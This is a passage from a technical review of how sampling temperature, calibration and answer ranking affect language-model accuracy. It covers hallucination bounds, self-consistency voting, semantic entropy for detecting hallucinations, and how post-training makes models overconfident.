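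The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate, known as the Good–Turing estimate, of how much of the next batch of text will consist of facts missing from that data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to statements absent from its training data. Almost all of these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

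Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be much improved in general. They note that the theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to published articles, which tend to appear many times in the training data. Those errors must have another cause, such as a model too small to store everything.

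Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They conclude that generating only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To show this, they turn any language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability, and test the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate when generating is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a correction for miscalibration and another that is small when errors far outnumber valid statements.

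Birthdays are their main example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and there is no pattern to learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They note that a model could avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text, but it would then fail at the basic task of predicting language.

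Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained small, very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is the share of facts seen once minus miscalibration, so the error rate can be below that share.

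They then fine-tuned four larger models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10 per cent. Giving up calibration can therefore reduce errors, but not reliably.

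Miao and Kearns also checked how often T5-small's most probable completion of a prompt was correct. This accuracy stayed close to its level before the repetition began, although it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training. Meanwhile, the rate of false statements in free generation fell sharply.

### What the theorem implies for cooling

None of these experiments changed the temperature, but its effect is easy to calculate for the nearly calibrated model that Kalai and Vempala construct. Suppose the model spreads a probability of 0.8 evenly over 100 facts from its training data and 0.2 evenly over 10,000 unseen statements, nearly all of them false. Suppose also that a fifth of future facts are unseen, which makes the model calibrated. At T = 1, about 20 per cent of its output is false, and each known fact is 400 times as probable as each unseen statement. Applying T = 0.5 to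 whole statements raises that ratio to 160,000, so the unseen statements make up only 0.06 per cent of the output.

Cooling has made this model miscalibrated by 0.20, and the theorem's lower bound on its error rate is now negligible. The errors fell because cooling favours statements with higher probability and those are the true ones, so the improvement again depends on ranking. Miscalibration alone does not reduce errors, since at T = 2 the model is even more miscalibrated, by 0.63, and 83 per cent of its output consists of unseen statements.

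The improvement reduces variety. Without a prompt, greedy decoding would repeat a single statement forever. Lowering the temperature can make unseen statements rare, but they remain possible at any temperature above 0. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show in the same theoretical setting that a model, calibrated or not, is guaranteed to avoid errors only if it never produces a statement from outside its training data. If it does produce such statements, nearly all of them are false with high probability. Das and Srivastava tested their theory only on simple word-sequence models, so it remains open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

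The theory gives less support for low temperature when a user asks a specific question. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, and all unseen statements are assumed equally likely to be true, then every date has the same chance of being right. The covariance is then zero, and a guess is right about once in 365 times at any temperature. Greedy decoding makes the model repeat the same wrong date. It reliably avoids an error on such a question only if the model gives "I don't know" more probability than any single date.

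### The reply from full calibration

Defenders of the calibration argument can fairly reply that neither model in examples (b) and (c) is fully calibrated. Full calibration makes each answer's probability equal to its true rate, so the ranking cannot be wrong. Full calibration therefore guarantees that greedy decoding is the best choice, although example (a) shows that greedy decoding can be best without it.

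The reply also holds when the probabilities are slightly wrong. If every answer's probability is within 0.05 of its true rate, the top answer's true rate is at most 0.05 below its probability, and no other answer's true rate is more than 0.05 above the top answer's probability. Greedy decoding therefore loses at most 10 percentage points compared with the best possible choice, and loses nothing if the top two probabilities are more than 0.10 apart. This guarantee requires every answer's probability to be close to its true rate, so it does not cover example (b), where the top answer's probability is exactly right but the other two are each off by 0.21.

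A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is fully calibrated on birthdays it has never seen, but it ranks no date above another, so its accuracy is the same at every temperature. A large calibration error also does not mean that greedy decoding performs badly. In example (a), the largest error is 0.30, which allows a loss of up to 60 points, but the actual loss is zero.

Full calibration is also inconvenient to establish if the goal is only to choose a temperature. Checking it requires knowing how often each answer on the list is correct, and those rates directly show whether the top answer is the one most often correct. Calibration results are more useful when someone else has already measured them on similar questions, if they cover the lower-ranked answers as well as the top one.

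## The case for sampling several answers and comparing them

The arguments from calibration and from ranking both treat an answer as a single item on a list, whose probability rises or falls with the temperature. This is accurate for one-token answers. Longer answers are chains of tokens, temperature acts on each token separately, and many different chains can express the same answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) therefore defines the probability of an answer a as a sum over every text that leads to it:

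P(a) = Σ p(y), over all texts y whose final answer is a

The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it. There are far too many texts to add up, but the share of samples that end in the answer estimates this total, as in the confidence measure of Nakkiran and colleagues. Sampling several answers is useful because this share helps both to choose an answer and to judge how far to trust it, and a single run can't show this share at any temperature.

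### Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer

The two-token example of Mattei and Loureiro shows how far tokens and answers can come apart. Each token is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51; after a 0, it is 1 with probability only 0.01. Multiplying along each path gives the probabilities of the four possible texts:

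- (1,1): 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.260
- (1,0): 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250
- (0,0): 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.485
- (0,1): 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.005

Greedy decoding picks 1 at the first step, because 0.51 is more than 0.49, and then picks 1 again. It returns (1,1), although (0,0) is nearly twice as probable.

Mattei and Loureiro use the example only to study randomness, but it extends to correctness if each text is a complete answer and the model is fully calibrated over the four. Then (0,0) is correct on 48.5 per cent of the questions with these probabilities, (1,1) on 26 per cent, and so on. Greedy decoding picks (1,1), so it is right 26 per cent of the time. A single draw at T = 1 is right about 37 per cent of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). The most common answer among many draws is (0,0), which is right 48.5 per cent of the time.

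| Temperature | One draw, tempering each token | One draw, tempering whole answers | Most common of many draws, tempering each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 40.3% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 34.8% | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| 0.05 | 32.8% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Limit of 0 | 26.0% | 48.5% | 26.0% |

The second column shows that when users lower the temperature setting, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls, even though the model is fully calibrated. Cooling a fully calibrated model is guaranteed not to lower its accuracy only if the temperature acts on the probabilities of complete answers, as in the third column. Cooling can also make a vote among samples pick the wrong answer, as the last column shows. Below a temperature of about 0.083, (1,1) becomes the most common answer, so drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

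Ordinary temperature rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every token, whereas whole-sequence tempering, also called power sampling, rescales them only once, over complete texts (*Power-SMC* (2026)). In the example, a first token of 0 makes the second token almost certain, but under ordinary temperature this doesn't affect how often 0 is chosen. At T = 0.5, ordinary temperature starts with 0 in 48 per cent of runs and power sampling in 64 per cent. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) states that, in general, power sampling favours tokens with a few highly probable continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens with several less probable ones.

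Exact power sampling is infeasible, so researchers approximate it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites part of a finished text and accepts or rejects each change according to the model's probabilities for the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro also cite a 2023 approximation by Shih, Sadigh and Ermon that gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary temperature.

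Even exact power sampling would not solve the problem of one answer having several wordings. In the earlier example, where "Lyon" has a probability of 0.4 and "Paris" and "It's Paris" have 0.3 each, power sampling also converges on Lyon as the temperature falls, because "Lyon" is the most probable single text. Finding the most probable meaning requires adding the probabilities of its different wordings, which counting sampled answers does.

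Lowering the temperature can also make the two-token model's text as a whole slightly more random. Its entropy rises from 1.053 nats at T = 0.5 to 1.077 nats at T = 0.1.

### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of comparing samples, self-consistency, in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step, and sample N complete responses at a temperature above 0.
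2. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Counting answers requires recognising when two are the same. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are equal but written differently, and notes that mathematical systems often use symbolic algebra software to match them.

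The early gains from voting were large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with a single chain of reasoning, and 74.4 per cent with a vote among 40 chains. The correct answer can win such a vote with only 30 per cent of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered enough that none of them gets as many.

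Taking more samples raises accuracy only where the correct answer is the most common one, although the *Guide* also claims that it always does. If there are two candidate answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.6, a single sample is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote among five is right 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among enough samples is almost always right. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, a vote among five lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 per cent, and accuracy falls towards zero with more samples. Voting therefore needs no calibration, but it does depend on within-question ranking. Greedy decoding depends on it too, but ranks tokens instead of whole answers.

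If a model's answer-level probabilities are fully calibrated, its most probable answer is the best choice. The calibration argument then supports sampling several answers at T = 1 and choosing the most common one, which is the reliable way to find that answer. Lowering the temperature takes less compute and works when the most probable tokens happen to lead to the most probable answer.

### The best temperature for a vote

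*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, raising the temperature tended to make single samples less accurate but a vote over many samples more accurate, provided there were enough samples for the vote's result to settle. The best temperature for the vote was then often near 1.0. With few samples it was lower, because the vote needed more samples to settle at higher temperatures.

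A common explanation is that voting cancels errors only if they differ between samples. Lowering the temperature makes each sample slightly better but also makes the samples more alike. It also changes which answer wins a large vote, as the two-token example shows, so a vote at T = 0.2 does not simply reach the result of a vote at T = 1 with fewer samples.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found the same dependence on sample size. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, the best temperature tended to rise with the number of samples, though the best range changed little beyond 32. At each sample size, accuracy rose to a single peak as temperature increased and then declined, with fairly little change near the peak.

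The best range also depended on training: it was lowest for the base model, higher for the instruction-tuned version and highest for a version trained on such problems. For votes over many samples, Du and colleagues suggest temperatures of 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. The range for general-purpose models is below the optimum near 1.0 that Li and colleagues often found. Part of this gap may arise because Du and colleagues report the midpoint of the range that comes within two percentage points of the best accuracy, rather than the single best temperature.

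Voting fails at high temperatures because the sampled text becomes incoherent. Du and colleagues measured the average entropy of the token probabilities and found that it rises slowly with temperature, then sharply. When they forced the model to follow its greedy text instead, the entropy stayed low at the same temperatures, so the jump must come mostly from errors in the sampled text, where one badly chosen token makes further mistakes more likely. They use this pattern to choose a temperature without labelled answers, by finding the point where the logarithm of the entropy starts to curve upwards. This temperature was close to the best one in their tests, which covered mathematics and code.

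Li and colleagues instead adjust the temperature for each question. After five samples, they compare the vote shares of the two leading answers and change the temperature by 0.1. They lower it if the gap is small for the planned number of samples, to help the samples converge on one answer, and raise it if the gap is large, to explore alternatives. On MATH with 40 samples, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B from 36.5 to 38.7 per cent, averaged over ten starting temperatures. But the best fixed temperature reached 40.8 per cent, compared with 41.0 for the best adaptive run, so the scheme mainly protects against a bad initial choice. It also makes the final vote shares hard to interpret as confidence, since it lowers the temperature on the questions where the samples disagree.

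There is little evidence on factual questions. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes one comparison on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When answers were sampled for a vote, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed accuracy from 59.0 to 58.7 per cent. The same increase raised accuracy by 1.2 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 0.7 on MATH. The TruthfulQA result gives no sign that voting on factual questions needs a low temperature, but it may not carry over to ordinary language models, because diffusion models don't write strictly from left to right.

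### Semantic entropy

A vote returns an answer even when the samples hardly agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the disagreement itself. It is mainly used to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output. The method samples N answers to a question and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues did the sorting with a language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. The formula then uses the share of answers in each group:

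SE = −Σ_k (n_k / N) · log(n_k / N)

where n_k is the number of answers in group k. If ten answers about Australia's capital split into six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten mean Canberra, it is 0, even if every wording is different. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30, when no two agree. A system can then flag or withhold answers whose semantic entropy is above some threshold.

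The threshold has to depend on the number of samples, because more samples produce more meanings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 175 programming problems at T = 1 and found that average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly.

Semantic entropy and self-consistency both need samples that can differ, and lowering the temperature makes differences less likely. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on the easy question and 0.6 on the hard one. The table shows how often ten samples all agree.

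| Temperature | Easy question (0.9 against 0.1) | Hard question (0.6 against 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 35% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 84% |

At T = 0.5, ten identical answers are a good sign that the question is easy. At T = 0.1 they mean little, because a hard question usually produces them too. Under greedy decoding, agreement carries no information. High temperatures also weaken the signal, since even easy questions then produce disagreement.

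*HACK* (2025) used semantic entropy to measure certainty in Mistral models and found more high-certainty hallucinations at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. The lower temperature made these false answers harder to recognise without correcting them.

### Temperature in hallucination detection

If lower temperatures hide disagreement between answers, sampling at higher temperatures should detect errors better, and several experiments support this. In tests on questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) separated right from wrong answers best at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, and gains levelled off after about 15 samples. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports that semantic entropy's score rose from 0.55 at T = 0.3 to 0.70 at T = 1.0 and 0.77 at T = 1.4. The paper's own measure, Inv-Entropy, scored between 0.75 and 0.80 at all four temperatures tested, with no trend, so warmer sampling does not help every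 uncertainty measure.

A broader test found no best temperature. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions and varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally made it less common for all the samples to share one meaning, as expected, but did not consistently improve detection. The clearest contrast involved classifiers that combine sampled meanings with token probabilities:

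- On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.634 at T = 0.5 to 0.706 at T = 1.2.
- On AmbigQA, whose questions can have several valid answers, it fell from 0.700 at T = 0.5 to 0.461 at T = 1.2, which is slightly worse than chance.

With about 200 questions in each set, the rise on HotpotQA could be noise, but the fall on AmbigQA is less likely to be. A plausible reason for the fall is that AmbigQA questions often have several correct answers. A model asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial can correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction, so extra variety among the samples is a poor sign of whether any of them is wrong.

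Detection from reasoning steps showed no steady trend with temperature either. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled several completions after each step of a chain of reasoning and checked whether uncertainty about the answer fell at every step. Chains where it did were correct more often than the others, by 23 percentage points at T = 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0.

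Some of these comparisons also change the errors being detected. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, trained detectors on attention maps, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The detectors worked better on answers sampled at higher temperatures, even with equal numbers of true and false answers at each temperature. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may differ in kind. If they are just more obvious, easier detection doesn't justify sampling answers at those temperatures.

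### One cool answer with warmer samples

A system can answer at one temperature and measure its confidence at another. It can give the user one greedy or low-temperature answer, then draw further samples at a higher temperature only to estimate how far to trust that answer. In the Canberra example, greedy decoding answers "Canberra", and about 30 of 50 samples at T = 1 agree, which gives a confidence of 0.6. Samples at T = 0.2 would agree about 97 per cent of the time, so the confidence depends on the temperature of the extra samples even though the answer does not. Only testing can show whether either figure matches the model's real accuracy.

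This split design has been common in research on semantic entropy since Kuhn and colleagues used it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls it ad hoc, because the answer and the uncertainty come from different distributions, and recommends taking the answer from the largest group of samples instead. In its tests, this separated right from wrong answers better, as did replacing the usual fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 with a fitted one. However, the two designs can return different answers, so their uncertainty scores are not tested on exactly the same errors, which may explain part of the gain from switching designs.

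In the two-token model, the greedy answer is (1,1), and only 26 per cent of samples at T = 1 agree with it. With the split design, the user therefore learns that the answer is probably wrong, which greedy decoding alone would not reveal. But the same samples show that (0,0) is the better answer, and the split design ignores this because it uses them only for confidence.

Generating the answer separately from the samples still has advantages. A greedy answer is largely reproducible, whereas the winner of a close vote may change from run to run, and long responses may not yield a single winner. This design also weakens the case for treating temperature as one setting that must balance accuracy against information about uncertainty, because a system that can draw extra samples can use one temperature for the answer and another for estimating uncertainty.

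### The cost of repeated sampling

Comparing samples often takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one answer, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding Memories*. They found that much of this computation is repeated. When Llama2-7B-Chat answered the same question several times, more than 70 per cent of pairs of answers began with the same words. Their system stores the calculations for each answer and reuses them until a new answer diverges, without changing the output.

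They also increase the overlap by lowering the temperature for tokens that the system estimates are filler, such as "the", which rarely affect the meaning of an answer. The important tokens keep the original temperature. The two steps together made sampling up to three times faster without harming detection. Ten samples would still take at least three times as long as one, which may be acceptable for a medical question but not for a free chatbot with millions of users.

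### Samples that share an error

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it is for a correct answer that the model always gives. A vote does not help either, and a unanimous result could make the user more confident in a false claim.

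Such errors can be common in current models. Pawar and colleagues found that the share of hallucinations in which all samples formed a single group ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA to 99 per cent on a set of financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on all seven datasets, so it was often close to chance.

Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when all the samples agree in meaning. Pawar and colleagues scored each question by the average entropy of the leading token candidates, plus the variation in confidence between samples. When all the samples agreed, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven sets. With GPT-5.4 on questions about finance and law, the score reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy. Yet between 21 and 56 per cent of the hallucinations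 on which all samples agreed scored below the typical correct answer, so both methods missed many confident errors.

Raising the temperature can stop samples from agreeing on some wrong answers, but only if the model gives the correct answer appreciable probability. If the model gives a widespread misconception a probability of 0.99 at T = 1, all ten answers will repeat it in about 90 per cent of ten-sample sets. Detecting errors like these requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference document.

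### Grouping long answers

All these methods depend on deciding which answers mean the same thing. This is fairly easy for a city or a number, but two long answers can agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth. Strict grouping puts almost every answer in its own group, so semantic entropy is high even when the main claims agree, while lenient grouping counts the two answers as the same and misses the fact they disagree on.

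The 99 per cent figure for financial summaries probably reflects lenient grouping as well as shared errors. Pawar and colleagues converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped summaries whose lists were similar enough. Replacing one company's revenue with another's barely changes the list, so a summary with the wrong revenue can be grouped with a correct one.

Measuring how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into groups, sometimes helps. With GPT-5.4, a graded version of semantic entropy raised the AUROC on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same method scored 0.47, below the 0.50 of standard semantic entropy.

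## Whether the probabilities of real models track correctness

Tests on real models can undermine the calibration argument for a low temperature while supporting the ranking argument, which requires only that more probable answers be correct more often. The results depend heavily on the model's post-training.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

In an early test, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that question-answering models such as T5, though accurate for their time, gave candidate answers probabilities that only loosely matched the answers' chance of being correct. Fitting a temperature on labelled data consistently improved the match.

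Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers in the prompt (A), (B) and so on, and measured the probability the model gave each letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on several large test collections, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and even TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. The calibration charts pool the probabilities of all the options, so they test more than confidence calibration but less than full calibration.

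Calibration depended on the lettered-option format. Without lettered options, a model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer, and Kadavath and colleagues would not expect those probabilities to be calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model that is well calibrated between listed answers may therefore still fail to identify when all of them are wrong.

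The GPT-4 Technical Report compares one model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base version's confidence generally matched how often it was correct, and post-training made the match significantly worse. Yet the two versions were equally accurate, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

Calibration also differed greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

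### Calibration of sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to open questions, where the model writes its own answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that agreed, and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. For factual questions, a second model (Qwen3-14B-Instruct) shortens each response to its core answer, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle", and then checks whether pairs of core answers agree. For most mathematical answers, text matching is enough.

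They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets:

- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o
- GSM8K, the school mathematics set
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics

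Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held on all four datasets, even for models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On the two factual datasets, no setting was mainly underconfident.

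The differences were large for three sizes of Qwen3 on competition mathematics. The figures below are a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, where 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy typically differ by about two percentage points.

| Version and answer style | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, one sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
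| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, one sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. A result this extreme suggests a formatting problem. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when asked for a short phrase, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. In the one-sentence rows, which are a safer comparison, the error is still about 0.5 after post-training, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 before.

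Chain of thought made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but often only a weak plurality of samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the correct answer to every question, the confidence is 0.6 and the accuracy is 1, so the calibration error is 0.4 even though the model always ranks the correct answer first. Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test chain of thought on factual questions, so its effect there remains open.

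### Why ordinary training can produce calibration

Base models are calibrated about the meanings of their answers, which is surprising because they are trained only to predict tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that training removes any miscalibration that the model could easily correct.

Suppose a model has confidence c in its top answer on a group of questions, and that answer is correct on a share a of them. Consider a correction that multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^t and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The training loss is the average of −log(probability of the actual text), and the correction changes it by

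ΔL(t) = log(1 − c + c · e^t) − a · t

The slope of this curve at t = 0 is c − a. If the model is 70 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative t reduces the loss. The best correction multiplies the probabilities of the top answer's wordings by 0.64 before renormalizing, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. If c = a, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of t reduces the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated at the answer level exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss.

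The argument needs two further steps, which the theory supports only partly. The first assumes that training on text leaves no easy improvement unused. The second concerns which corrections are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers meaning "Sydney" rarer, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the answer has appeared. It can do this if it can predict from the question alone how likely its own answer is to mean "Sydney". That prediction doesn't require information about whether Sydney is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can make such predictions throughout the answer, the correction takes little extra computation.

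This would explain why chain of thought weakens calibration. A model can usually predict its own answer to a question about a capital city, but its answer to a hard mathematics problem depends on reasoning it has not yet written. To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, how often each final answer would occur. They did this for all three answer styles on GSM8K. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, which happened mainly with chain of thought. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and style on one dataset, but it is practical because it predicts calibration without needing to know the correct answers.

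The theory applies to any training that uses the same loss, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. It does not rule out calibration after training on preferences or rewards, but it gives no reason to expect it. Consistent with this, the base and supervised versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

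The same reasoning may explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident. Developers often keep training classifiers as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss on new data rises, whereas language model developers usually stop before that happens.

The mechanism does not produce full calibration, which would guarantee that lowering the temperature cannot reduce accuracy. Full calibration would require a separate correction for every possible list of probabilities, which is too much for a model to learn, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider it too strong a property to expect in general. Confidence calibration is enough to justify choosing the top answer when that answer has more than half of the probability. Base models probably meet this condition often on easy trivia, but less often on a deliberately hard set such as SimpleQA.

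Even confidence calibration may fail on questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a dataset on which base models could be miscalibrated, because its questions are unlike most of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on that dataset, but their prompts listed the correct answer among the options.

### How post-training sharpens probabilities

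Reward training changes the objective. Suppose a correct response earns 1 point and an incorrect one 0, the model gives answer i a probability q_i, and that answer is correct with probability c_i. The average reward is then Σ_i q_i c_i, which is the expected accuracy from the covariance formula. It is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct, so reward training pushes the model's own probabilities towards what greedy decoding would produce.

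Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result then gives answer i a probability proportional to

p_i · exp(r_i / β)

where p_i is its original probability and r_i its average reward. DPO aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. In the three-option example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose each answer's reward equals its chance of being correct and β is 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The order is the same, but the model is now overconfident in its top answer.

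Unlike lowering the temperature, reward training can also change how answers rank by probability. If Sydney starts with half of Canberra's probability, a reward advantage of 0.7β is enough to put Sydney first. This is unlikely if a reliable checker assigns the rewards, but it could happen if they come from people who prefer answers that sound right.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the sharpening as Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model was already badly overconfident at the start. Further training improved its reasoning but raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

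Other features of post-training add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are too confident when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these models give the same answer lower confidence if it appears to come from the user. That paper also blames tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and abstention scores 0, so developers who optimise for the test score encourage guessing.

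Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. The LLaVA results do not conflict with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, because LLaVA's fine-tuning is supervised and the theory predicts poor calibration from training on rewards and preferences.

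### Whether ranking survives

A model can lose its calibration and still rank answers well. The best early evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three tests. Since dividing by a single temperature keeps the options in the same order, this fix could work only if most of the miscalibration came from probabilities that were too extreme, and the more probable options were still correct more often on average.

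Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. Their models are also from 2022, and developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily.

If the repair is this simple, however, the post-trained model is already sampling at a low temperature when the setting is 1. In the three-option example, multiplying the logits by 2.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. If the answers are still correct at the original rates, a single draw at T = 1 is right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the calibrated model. Greedy decoding then adds only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 for the calibrated model. Lowering the temperature of such a model still improves accuracy, but post-training has already provided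 most of the benefit.

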